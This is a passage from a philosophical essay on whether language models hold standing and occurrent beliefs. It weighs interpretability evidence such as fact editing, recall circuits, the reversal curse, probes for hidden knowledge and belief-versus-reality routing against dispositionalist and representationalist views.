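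An earlier paper, *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021), gives a better test of whether an edit spreads to the right places. Hase and colleagues reasoned that changing a model's answer to "A viper is a vertebrate" should also change its answer to "A viper has a brain", but not to "A viper is venomous". They used other editing methods, on models with only about 100 million weights. Before any editing, the models answered paraphrases consistently less than 70% of the time, and results were mixed on whether their answers fit with what those answers implied. Editing became much less reliable after several edits in a row. Hase and colleagues also changed each belief in turn and recorded which others changed with it. Many of the connections were nonsensical, and changing some beliefs also changed a large fraction of the others.

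The numbers are weak evidence about today's much larger models, but the test is the right one for propositional modularity. Egan uses a variant of the Henry story to point out that the thesis allows him to lose several beliefs at once. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something. The thesis does exclude a change in one belief that alters an unrelated one merely because the two share weights. The formula for the edit suggests that some changes of this kind are unavoidable wherever keys overlap.

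Finding a fact is also different from being able to change it. Restoring activations had the greatest effect at layer 15, but edits carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took this as agreement, since both layers are in the middle of the network, and conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. But if an edit would work in many layers, its success in one of them is weak evidence that the original fact was there, because the edit could change the model's output without altering the stored fact. In practice, people have found that they can skip the locating step. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies the method to moral judgments, does so and edits the default layer set by a software toolkit.

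So engineers can write a fairly separate item into the weights, which makes the kind of hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues discussed more than a bare possibility. It is much less clear that training stores a model's other facts this way. Editing also does not settle Clouseau's case, because being able to insert a belief about the train does not show whether that belief played a part in a particular inference.

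### Belief without a separate store

A dispositionalist would say that it matters little whether weights store beliefs as separate items, because any arrangement of weights that sustains the right stable pattern of behaviour is enough for belief. On this view, the 1990 argument goes wrong in its first premise, that common sense requires beliefs to be separate inner states.

The dispositionalist still has to explain what it means to act because of one belief and not another. Andy Clark suggested a test: a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and calls the emergency services would not have called without believing that there had been a crash, but would have called without believing that cats have fur. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich replies with Clouseau again. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion using only the train belief.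 Without it, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly imply that the train belief played no part. Stich is right that such cases are not unusual. A dispositionalist could answer that when two beliefs would each have been enough, there is often no fact about which one was the cause. This answer gives up part of common sense, but a much smaller part than belief itself.

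Egan takes a position in between, on which beliefs are inner causes of behaviour but common-sense psychology includes no view about how they are built. Six-year-olds can explain people's actions by their beliefs, yet they show no sign of having opinions about cognitive architecture. Egan compares beliefs with the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics even though the complex of chemicals that makes it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Similarly, the belief that dogs have fur could be a separate state in psychology without corresponding to any distinct set of weights. Egan also suggests that a network's learning history and connection strengths may explain its standing beliefs, and that its current activations may explain its occurrent beliefs. Unlike a strict behaviourist, Egan thinks the right behaviour is not sufficient for having beliefs. If Martian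 scientists controlled a robot's every movement from a distance, it might behave just like a person and have no beliefs of its own.

Stich came to doubt the last step of the 1990 argument. Even if common sense is wrong about many features of beliefs, it does not follow that there are no beliefs.

These views differ when a model seems to hold a fact that it rarely uses. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public, so they could count how often each subject occurred. For rare facts, a measure of how well probes could separate the information in the activations reached 84%, but the models expressed the facts in their answers only 54% of the time. The gap was smaller in larger models. A representationalist can say that the model has the belief but often fails to retrieve it. A dispositionalist would say that a model believes a fact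 only partly, if at all, when it usually can't produce it. The probe results do not settle which view is right, because a probe may read information that the model does not use.

### Predicting a model's answers from one number

If belief is a pattern in behaviour, researchers can test for the pattern directly. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask whether a single degree of belief, inferred from some of a model's answers, predicts its other answers.

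The study used 500 cases of each of three kinds: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments with two possible outcomes. The model was asked 16 separate questions about every case. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Most of these decisions came in matched sets. For example, the model might be asked whether to screen a patient if the rule is to screen when the probability of disease is at least 33.3%, whether to take a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one if not, and whether to screen if a missed case is twice as bad as a needless test. Anyone who maximises the expected result should start saying yes to all three at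 the same degree of belief.

The statistical model gives each case one hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the degree of belief. For each decision $j$, it assumes that

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(\text{yes}_j) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p)$ is the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. The condition on $\beta_j$ means that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. This restriction matters, because with enough freedom in the formula one number could encode almost any behaviour. Smolin and Wilder estimated $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ on some cases. On new cases, they inferred $z$ from the three probability answers and predicted the decisions, and then did the reverse.

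Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. For the best models, they remained accurate when the formula was fitted to two of the three kinds of case and two of the three ways of framing the decision, then tested on the remaining kind and framing. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. In the best models, one stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

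Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder do not conclude that these models lack beliefs, because the models' answers still rose and fell with the hidden number, even though they did not apply the stated odds correctly. That seems fair, since people who dislike gambling also need more confidence to accept a bet.

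This is good evidence that strong models answer as if from one degree of belief, and it did not require searching for a separate store. It is less clearly evidence of standing belief, because the model reads about the patient in the prompt, and the weights presumably held no earlier opinion about that patient. The weights supply medical knowledge and a readiness to form an opinion, which is a disposition to believe.

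A further experiment with two of the models shows how much their answers depend on reasoning produced at the time. Smolin and Wilder had each model reason about a case five times and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped predict decisions made after another, as one would expect if the shared weights contribute a good deal. But answers given after the same reasoning as a decision generally predicted it better.

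### Behaviour in more than one setting

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers should begin with behaviour even if they hope to find the mechanism later. They borrow an example from neuroscience, in which nobody who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would discover that flight exists. People have to see birds flapping their wings before they can ask what feathers contribute.

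Their main complaint is about probes. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones may be tracking truth or what experts widely believe, which would give almost the same labels. Even a probe that tracked truth could not distinguish belief from acceptance, which is relying on a claim for one task, whether or not one believes it. Both states influence what a system does, and both can occur across many subjects. Philosophers tell them apart by changing the circumstances. A belief should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the practical stakes change, whereas acceptance can change with the stakes.

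Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to vary a model's prompt, tools, earlier conversation and training, and observe how it behaves. They prefer tests that a model would almost certainly fail without the capacity being tested. They admit that behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another, and regard the slow progress this implies as a virtue. Slow progress is less of a virtue when the worry is a goal that only rare inputs would activate, as it is with thought logging.

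Smolin and Wilder already vary the stakes to some extent. A winning bet could earn 2 points or 19, and the strongest models' choices fitted a fixed degree of belief with a threshold that moved roughly as the odds required, which is how a believer should behave. If the models had merely been accepting a claim for the task, their apparent degree of belief might have moved with the reward as well. But the points were imaginary and each prompt asked for a single decision, so a model had nothing to lose by sticking to its estimate.

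## How a stored fact becomes active

When the boy at the zoo asks about the animal, his mother's standing belief becomes active and she answers, but nobody can watch this happen in her head. In a language model, researchers can follow recall from layer to layer and intervene partway through. They understand recall best for prompts that give a subject and a relation but omit the answer, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple".

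### Recall in three stages

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced about 1,200 such prompts through each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using only prompts that the model completed correctly.

The early layers add a good deal of information about a subject, such as the company Beats Music, to the vector for its last token. Geva and colleagues read such vectors by treating each one as if it had come out of the last layer and listing the words it made most likely. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 words for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Most of this information came from the feed-forward blocks. Switching off ten early ones in a row cut the share of related words by about 88%, while switching off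 attention cut it by less than 30%.

Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last token of the prompt. When Geva and colleagues cut the attention links between the last token and the relation's words over several neighbouring layers, the probability of the right answer fell by 35% to 45%. Cutting the links to the subject had the most effect in higher layers, where the probability fell by up to 60%.

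In those higher layers, attention extracts the answer from the enriched subject. In 68% of GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention block's update to the last token's vector favoured the right answer over every other word. That answer had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention did more than copy the subject's most prominent association. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), models based on Qwen divide the work differently, holding factual associations more in their attention blocks than in their feed-forward blocks.

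Tokens never draw on later ones, so the vector for "Beats Music" is the same whether the next words are "is owned by" or "was founded in". The model therefore activates much of what it holds about the company before the question arrives, and then uses one item. In the warehouse model, a person fetches only the representation they need. Recall in a transformer looks more like Cowan's account, in which a large part of long-term memory becomes more accessible and a little of it enters the focus of attention. The enriched vector favours words rather than claims, so "Stark" could be on the list because Iron Man is Tony Stark or because he fights someone called Stark.

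### From Dallas to Austin

A belief should also serve as a premise. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas before answering. They asked whether the model also used Texas as an intermediate step or had simply memorised that "Austin" follows text like this.

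To find out, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks, built from 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the original units. They then traced which features influenced which others. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", and these combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". Since this was only a substitute, they tested the result on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the features that favour naming a capital made it write something that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

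This is about the strongest evidence there is for matching standing belief to weights and occurrent belief to activations. The weights hold the location of Dallas whether or not anyone asks about it. The prompt makes "Texas" active, and changing "Texas" changes the conclusion, as changing a premise should. The experiment also makes some progress on Clouseau's case, where Ramsey and colleagues could not say which stored item a network had used, because the intervention shows that the model's answer depended on "Texas".

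The model used a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published examples are successes. The features stand for Texas, not for the claim that Dallas is in Texas. Nothing in the trace looks like a stored sentence that the model retrieves, so if the claim is there at all, it is in the step from one set of features to the next.

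### Two facts without written reasoning

Dallas is a favourable example. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models on questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", which combine facts from Wikidata, a public database. The models had to answer without written reasoning. Detkov and colleagues removed questions with obvious shortcuts, and scored each model only on questions whose component facts it could give separately.

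| Facts to combine | From memory | From the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 37–64% | 100% |
| Three | not stated | at least 94% |
| Four | at most 12% | 81% for Kimi |

The ranges cover large models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families. In the prompt condition, invented names prevented the models from using memory, and 16 decoy chains of facts made it harder to guess. So the models can combine two facts when they read them in the prompt, but they often fail when both facts are in the weights, even though they can recall either one alone.

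The stages of recall suggest a reason. Early layers gather information about a subject when its name is in the text, but "Spielberg" isn't in the question about *Jaws*. If the model identifies Spielberg only in its middle layers, the early layers have already processed that token and can't look up when he was born. This fits the earlier research that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews, in which models often retrieved the intermediate item correctly but their higher layers then failed to use it.

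Zhang and Chen (2026) provide more evidence in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* by changing the model's design. They trained small models on artificial facts and asked two-step questions whose intermediate item had not appeared in any two-step training example. A standard transformer answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen then built models that run through their layers twice and feed the intermediate item back in as a token at the start of the second run. Two of the three versions answered almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. With ordinary training on every token, accuracy rose and then declined, so a second run alone isn't a full solution.

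Written reasoning gives an ordinary model a similar second run. Once the model has written "Spielberg", the name goes through the early layers as input, and they can add stored information about Spielberg to its representation.

### Retrieved or worked out

The philosopher Robert Audi distinguishes dispositional beliefs, which a person can retrieve from memory, from dispositions to believe, where the person would form the belief only when considering the question. The woman at the zoo has a dispositional belief that kangaroos are marsupials, but probably only a disposition to believe that kangaroos own no umbrellas.

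By this test, a model that can recall who directed *Jaws* and when Spielberg was born may have only a disposition to form a belief about the year in which the director of *Jaws* was born, rather than a standing belief about it. Whether it has even that disposition depends on what counts as "considering the question". Models often can't combine the two facts when they must answer directly, but probably can if they may write out an intermediate step. Allowing the step seems fairer, since nobody requires a person to consider a question in an instant.

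The Dallas prompt is harder to classify because the model apparently retrieved the answer and worked it out at the same time. People may do this too, for instance when they remember that 12 × 12 is 144 while calculating it. Audi's distinction therefore seems to apply to routes to an answer, and one answer can have several. The route matters when a fact changes. Suppose an engineer edited the weights so that the model placed Dallas in Oklahoma. The two-step route would then lead to Oklahoma City, but the shortcut would still favour Austin. Nobody could predict this conflict from the model's answer before the edit.

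### The reversal curse

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often can't do this. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". In one group of 30 facts, the name always came before the description, and in another group of 30, the description always came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings.

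When the order of the question matched the training text, the largest GPT-3 model answered 50% of questions correctly for the first group and 96.7% for the second. When the order was reversed, it scored 0% and 0.1%. For the facts that Berglund and colleagues had taught name first, the correct name was no more probable than a random one after a description.

The cause is at least partly how models are trained. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that a sentence of the form "A is B" directly trains a model to predict B from A, but not A from B. Most real facts appear in both orders somewhere in the training text, which hides the problem, but facts about celebrities' parents often don't. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents' names, it identified the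 child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This comparison is less clean than the one with invented facts because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text.

The failure is a problem for the idea that the weights hold a standing belief, because "Daphne Barrington is the director" and "The director is Daphne Barrington" express the same claim, or nearly the same. The model doesn't have a general inability to reverse sentences, since GPT-4 can do it when the sentence is in the prompt.

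Different training can improve answers to reversed questions without linking each fact to its reverse inside the model. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied methods that hide some words of a sentence and train the model to restore them. On facts about fictional celebrities, two such methods raised accuracy on reversed questions to 86% and 45%, but accuracy was zero if training never hid the item that the reversed question asks for. The activations for each fact were also far from those for its reverse. With one method, a simple classifier could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts.

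These models seem to have learned two entries where a person would have one belief. But the models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and the classifier could have missed a more complicated link between the entries. The same test would be useful for the method in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), which breaks the curse by changing only the training data.

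### Knowledge that answers do not show

Sometimes a model fails to give an answer even though its activations distinguish that answer from wrong ones. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge. They define knowledge by ranking. For each question, they form every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and calculate

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

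The score can be external, such as the probability that the model produces the answer or labels it true, or it can come from a probe on the model's activations. If the probe gives a higher $K$ than any external score, the model has hidden knowledge.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of them, and the probe did so in all eight.

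Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, sampling 1,000 answers to each. On average, $K$ was 40% higher with the probe than with the best outside score, but the difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

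This last result would have been less likely if the probe had merely learned to recognise the kind of answer the model tends to give. The correct examples in the probe's training were answers the model gave readily, so such a probe should have given a low score to an answer the model never produced.

The word "hidden" may still suggest too much. The probe reads the activations after the model has processed both the question and a proposed answer, so the experiment tests something closer to recognition than to recall. A person who can't think of an actor's name may pick it out of a list immediately, and we would not usually say they had been hiding it. The model may also never use the information the probe reads, as with the rare facts that Ye and colleagues studied.

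### Storage or recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to see whether the models' factual errors are mostly failures to recall facts they hold.

They count a fact as encoded if the model supplies it correctly more than half the time for at least one of two prompts containing the passage that leads up to it in the original article. They count it as known only if the model answers each of four questions about it, two in each direction, correctly more than half the time.

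The strongest models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but, without written reasoning, failed to recall 26% to 34%. The gap between encoding and recall was widest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and could recall 84.6% of those. For the least visited fifth, it encoded 94.5% and could recall 63.3% of those.

Larger models mainly encoded more facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures became a larger share of the errors. That larger share is compatible with the smaller gap between probes and answers that Ye and colleagues found in larger models, because a model that stores more facts also has more facts it can fail to recall.

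A model that completes a familiar passage seems to have stored more than the words. In models built for written reasoning, such reasoning made available 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not recalled, compared with at most 20% of facts that were not encoded. If the passages had triggered only a verbal habit, it would be surprising for the same facts to become available in answer to differently worded questions.

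Training can also improve recall directly. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for giving a correct answer, until an answer it rarely gave becomes its usual one. This works only if the model sometimes gives the right answer, so it would not help with the answers that Gekhman and colleagues failed to obtain in 1,000 attempts.

### Why writing helps a model remember

Written reasoning is obviously useful when a question combines several facts, but it is less obvious why it should help with a question about a single fact. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two explanations, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

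One explanation is that writing gives the model more computation, whatever it writes. To test this, researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. When asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without reasoning. It gave the correct answer, 2018, after either its own uninformative reasoning or the filler. A single "Let me think." wasn't enough. On the harder set, more filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, after which adding more reduced accuracy.

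The other explanation is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to reach, as thinking of one thing can bring another to mind in people. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off. This helped more than filler of similar length. In one example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but it could after seeing the names of the first nine. (One could also call this counting, in which case the model partly worked out the answer.)

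This kind of recall can lead to wrong answers, because the related facts may be false. On the two sets of questions, reasoning that contained only correct facts led to a correct answer 41.4% and 71.1% of the time, compared with 26.4% and 32.2% when at least one fact was false. Part of the difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

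Models also don't retrieve stored facts as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) shows that models trained to reason do better on factual questions when the prompt tells them to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. Further training can improve how they reason towards a fact.

Both groups at Google compare these failures to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people can't produce a word they know. The comparison fits the gap between storage and recall, and the way related thoughts can close it. But people in that state are typically confident that they know the word. The experiments test whether models can recognise or eventually produce an answer, not whether they have a sense beforehand that the answer is there.

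### How much work is too much?

In Chalmers's definition, dispositional attitudes are typically inactive but "can be activated". These results bear on the objection that this definition ignores how much work activation takes, and what kind. For example, two networks might both correctly judge that "kangaroos are marsupials or the moon is cheese" is true. One has stored this claim and looks it up. The other looks up the fact about kangaroos and applies a general procedure for "or". By Chalmers's definition, both have the same dispositional belief, although they work differently and might give different answers if someone removed the fact about kangaroos.

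One could repair the definition by counting a claim as a standing belief only if the model can activate it within a set amount of work. That would exclude most of the infinite list and fit the intuition that a mathematician who knows the axioms doesn't already believe every theorem.

However, no single quantity measures the work involved. A thousand tokens of filler and a thousand tokens of related facts take similar computation but affect recall differently, and past some length more filler makes recall worse. A list of possible answers may enable recall when no amount of extra computation does. So a limit on computation would also need a description of the prompt and of what the model may write.

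Dropping dispositional attitudes and describing only the circuits seems premature, because circuit tracing gives satisfying results for only a minority of prompts. Even if tracing worked perfectly, this would lose something, since people who ask what a model believes about a drug's side effects usually want to know what it will say and do.

### Access for a purpose

The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe a person's information more flexibly, with an access table that lists purposes and the information available for each. For example, most English speakers struggle to name a word that ends in "mt", but when asked whether "dreamt" ends in "mt", they immediately agree. Elga and Rayo would say that these speakers have the information about "dreamt" for the purpose of answering that question, but not for the purpose of naming a word.

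The fact that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother would be available to GPT-4 for naming Cruise's mother, but not for naming Pfeiffer's son unless the prompt stated the fact. These claims contradict each other only if one insists on a single answer to whether GPT-4 believes that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother.

The results from Calderon and colleagues can fill in such a table for many facts at once. Their example is the band Oasis, whose first gig was at a club called the Boardwalk. The figures are for facts that GPT-5 encoded.

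| Purpose | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the fact after the passage that leads up to it | All, by definition | Not tested |
| Answering in the original direction ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") | 82.9% | About 95% |
| Answering in reverse ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?") | 74% | About 93% |

Multiple-choice questions would need further rows. In that format, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models and easier for nine. So the models seem able to use the stored association in both directions but have difficulty producing the name. This fits Elga and Rayo's "dreamt" example well, but it fits the invented facts in Berglund and colleagues' experiment less well, because there the right name had no advantage over a random one. "Reversal curse" may therefore cover two conditions, one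 in which the model can recognise the reversed fact but not produce it, and one in which it has learned nothing usable in that direction.

A table with enough rows could describe any behaviour, so it is more useful the fewer rows it needs. Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to the wording of the source with more natural versions, and found no significant difference in any of 104 tests. The table therefore needs separate rows for direction, for written reasoning and for recognising an answer, but apparently not for each way of phrasing the same question.

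A yes-or-no verdict is still possible, but someone has to choose which rows it depends on. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as "encoded" if the model succeeds in at least one of two favourable settings, but as "known" only if it succeeds on all four questions. Ordinary talk about belief falls somewhere between these definitions. We still say a woman believes something if she once fails to recall it, but we would hesitate if she could produce it only by reciting the page where she read it.

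## Whether an activation can be a judgment

Claude 3.5 Haiku had "Texas" active while it worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model might also have an active representation of a whole claim, such as that kangaroos lay eggs. It might be judging that the claim is true, supposing it to see what would follow, representing what a confused child in the prompt thinks, or merely processing the words. In a person these are different attitudes to the same claim, and only judging is an occurrent belief. Finding the claim among the activations therefore doesn't show that the model is judging it to be true, because something also has to settle which attitude the model takes to it.

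### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal representation of truth, by which they mean a way for the model to tag a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and to use that tag when generating text. They propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to some degree.

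The first is accuracy. The tags should mostly be right on questions whose answers we would expect the model to know. Someone interpreting an unknown language similarly starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, though not about monetary policy. But Friedman and Duede raise the problem that an accurate probe may be tracking what is widely believed. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined some accurate probes whose data did not include sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they let the probes train on other negations.

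Coherence requires the tags to be consistent with each other. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same tag as "The dog is to the left of the cup", and a model that strongly believes that Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France. Researchers can test this without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to one. Coherence is a weak test by itself because false claims, such as those in a novel, can also be coherent.

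Under uniformity, one method of reading the tags should work across subjects. A probe that can read truth from sentences about cities should also be able to read it from sentences about plants. If the direction that marks truth for cities marks falsehood for plants, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as two codes. They admit that this criterion is partly for the researchers' benefit. A model could track truth piecemeal and would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them.

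The last criterion is use. Suppose a prompt says that it is raining, that you want to stay dry, and that you can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the tag functioned as a belief. Likewise, pushing "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsehood should make the model recommend a $75 record player as cheaper than a $50 one. Use is hard to test in general because what a belief leads a system to do depends on the system's aims, and a liar needs true beliefs as much as an honest speaker does.

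These criteria apply to a code, such as a direction in activation space, more than to any one activation. They are good at excluding features that merely correlate with truth, but less good at separating judgment from supposition. Someone who supposes that kangaroos lay eggs can draw consistent conclusions from it and act on them within the exercise, which satisfies both coherence and use. Accuracy separates the two better, since people freely suppose things that are false, but it does so only on average and cannot classify a single case.

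Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria on decoder-only models, the usual kind of language model. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the vectors that pass from layer to layer and on the output of single attention heads (the parallel comparisons in an attention block). Large models did well on accuracy and met the use criterion, since moving activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did. Coherence was only moderate. Uniformity held when the probes were trained on diverse data, which produced directions that were consistent across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for single heads.

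The uniformity result is weaker than it may sound, because training a probe on many subjects favours whatever direction they share, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein hoped to read beliefs on subjects outside the training data. The moderate coherence score is more worrying, because coherence ought to distinguish a belief from a loose association. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have attitudes to claims on some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which requires only that a state play roughly the right causal role. This conclusion seems about as strong as the evidence supports.

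### Anna's blue cup

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, study a case where the attitude matters more than the content. In their prompt, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is actually red. Models with 7 billion or more parameters can usually complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". Steele and colleagues wanted to know where in the activations "blue" is marked as Anna's belief.

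They first looked for a small slice of the activations that carries the colour. They tested a slice by copying it from a prompt with one colour into a prompt with another and checking whether the answer changed to match. A slice found using only questions about belief also changed the answers to questions about reality, and vice versa, with 87% to 95% of its full effect in models from three families. This slice, which they call the value slot, therefore holds a colour without indicating whose view it belongs to. They got similar results with materials instead of colours.

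A second slice, the router, sits at the last token of the question and determines whose view the model reports. Steele and colleagues took a router from a separate text about someone's belief regarding a different object in a third colour. They put it into the bare question "The cup is", which the models normally complete with the real colour. The models then always gave Anna's colour, not the third colour. A router taken from a statement about reality had the opposite effect, and neither router was a good substitute for the other. Removing the belief router from an ordinary run of one model, OLMo-2-7B, reduced its accuracy about Anna's belief from 95.6% to zero.

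So it would be a mistake to call the active "blue" an occurrent belief. It is only part of a claim, and the same slot would hold "blue" if the cup really were blue and nobody believed it. If anything here resembles a judgment, it is the value combined with the router's selection, and they combine only when a question arrives. Even before the question, a probe on the colour words in one Qwen model could tell the belief clause from the reality clause perfectly in layers 1 to 28, but the slice that controls the answer doesn't carry that information. The experiments used only a few sentence templates, and Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of this amounts to belief.

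Even the answer about reality is not obviously a judgment, because the cup does not exist and "reality" here means what the prompt says is so. The same problem affects *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), which reports that probes on certain attention heads of Mistral-7B could read both what a character in a story believes and what is actually true in the story, with over 75% accuracy. The "self" in the title presumably refers to the second of these. But a model could represent what is true in a story without believing it, just as the reader of a detective novel can know who the murderer is without believing that anyone has died.

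Supposition may work like Anna's belief. Steele and Wen (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, find the same arrangement of slot and router for beliefs, memories, hypotheticals and pictures, such as a portrait that shows a red flower as purple. Beliefs about beliefs also seem to reuse the slot. In the one model where Steele and colleagues could test this, a slice trained on what one person believes also controlled answers about what a second person thinks the first believes, but the router was different. In these models, whether content is believed or supposed seems to depend more on how the model reads it out than on where it is kept. Philosophers sometimes distinguish the two by location, picturing beliefs as sentences in a "belief box" and suppositions as sentences in another box.

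The selection can also go wrong. When a user states a belief and asks the model to confirm that they hold it, the model may instead answer whether the belief is true. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) traces errors about false beliefs to this confusion. Models that made the error paid more attention to the claim inside the belief, and suppressing that attention partly corrected the error in at least one model. Adding a single instruction also raised accuracy. So if a model answers "no" when a user asks "Do I believe that kangaroos lay eggs?", the answer may well express a judgment about kangaroos rather than about what the user believes.

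### Truth directions that move with the text

If a direction in activation space marks what a model takes to be true, relevant evidence should shift a sentence's position along it and irrelevant text should not. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, using sentence pairs such as "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet". They wrote that such directions suggest "a kind of occurrent belief".

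Schouten and colleagues trained one probe on Llama 2 7B using only answers without supporting statements. On school science questions, it gave answers an average probability of 0.50 when they stood alone, 0.78 after statements that supported them and 0.24 after statements that contradicted them. The probe responded to relevant evidence as a belief should, but unrelated statements, and even strings of random characters, moved it about as far. Irrelevant text had less effect on probes trained with the relevant statements present, but still a substantial one. In the larger Llama 2 13B, they shifted the activations for the supporting statements towards falsehood along the probe's direction, and the probability of the conclusions fell by up to about ten percentage points. The direction therefore seems to play some part in the model's inferences as well as reflecting their outcome.

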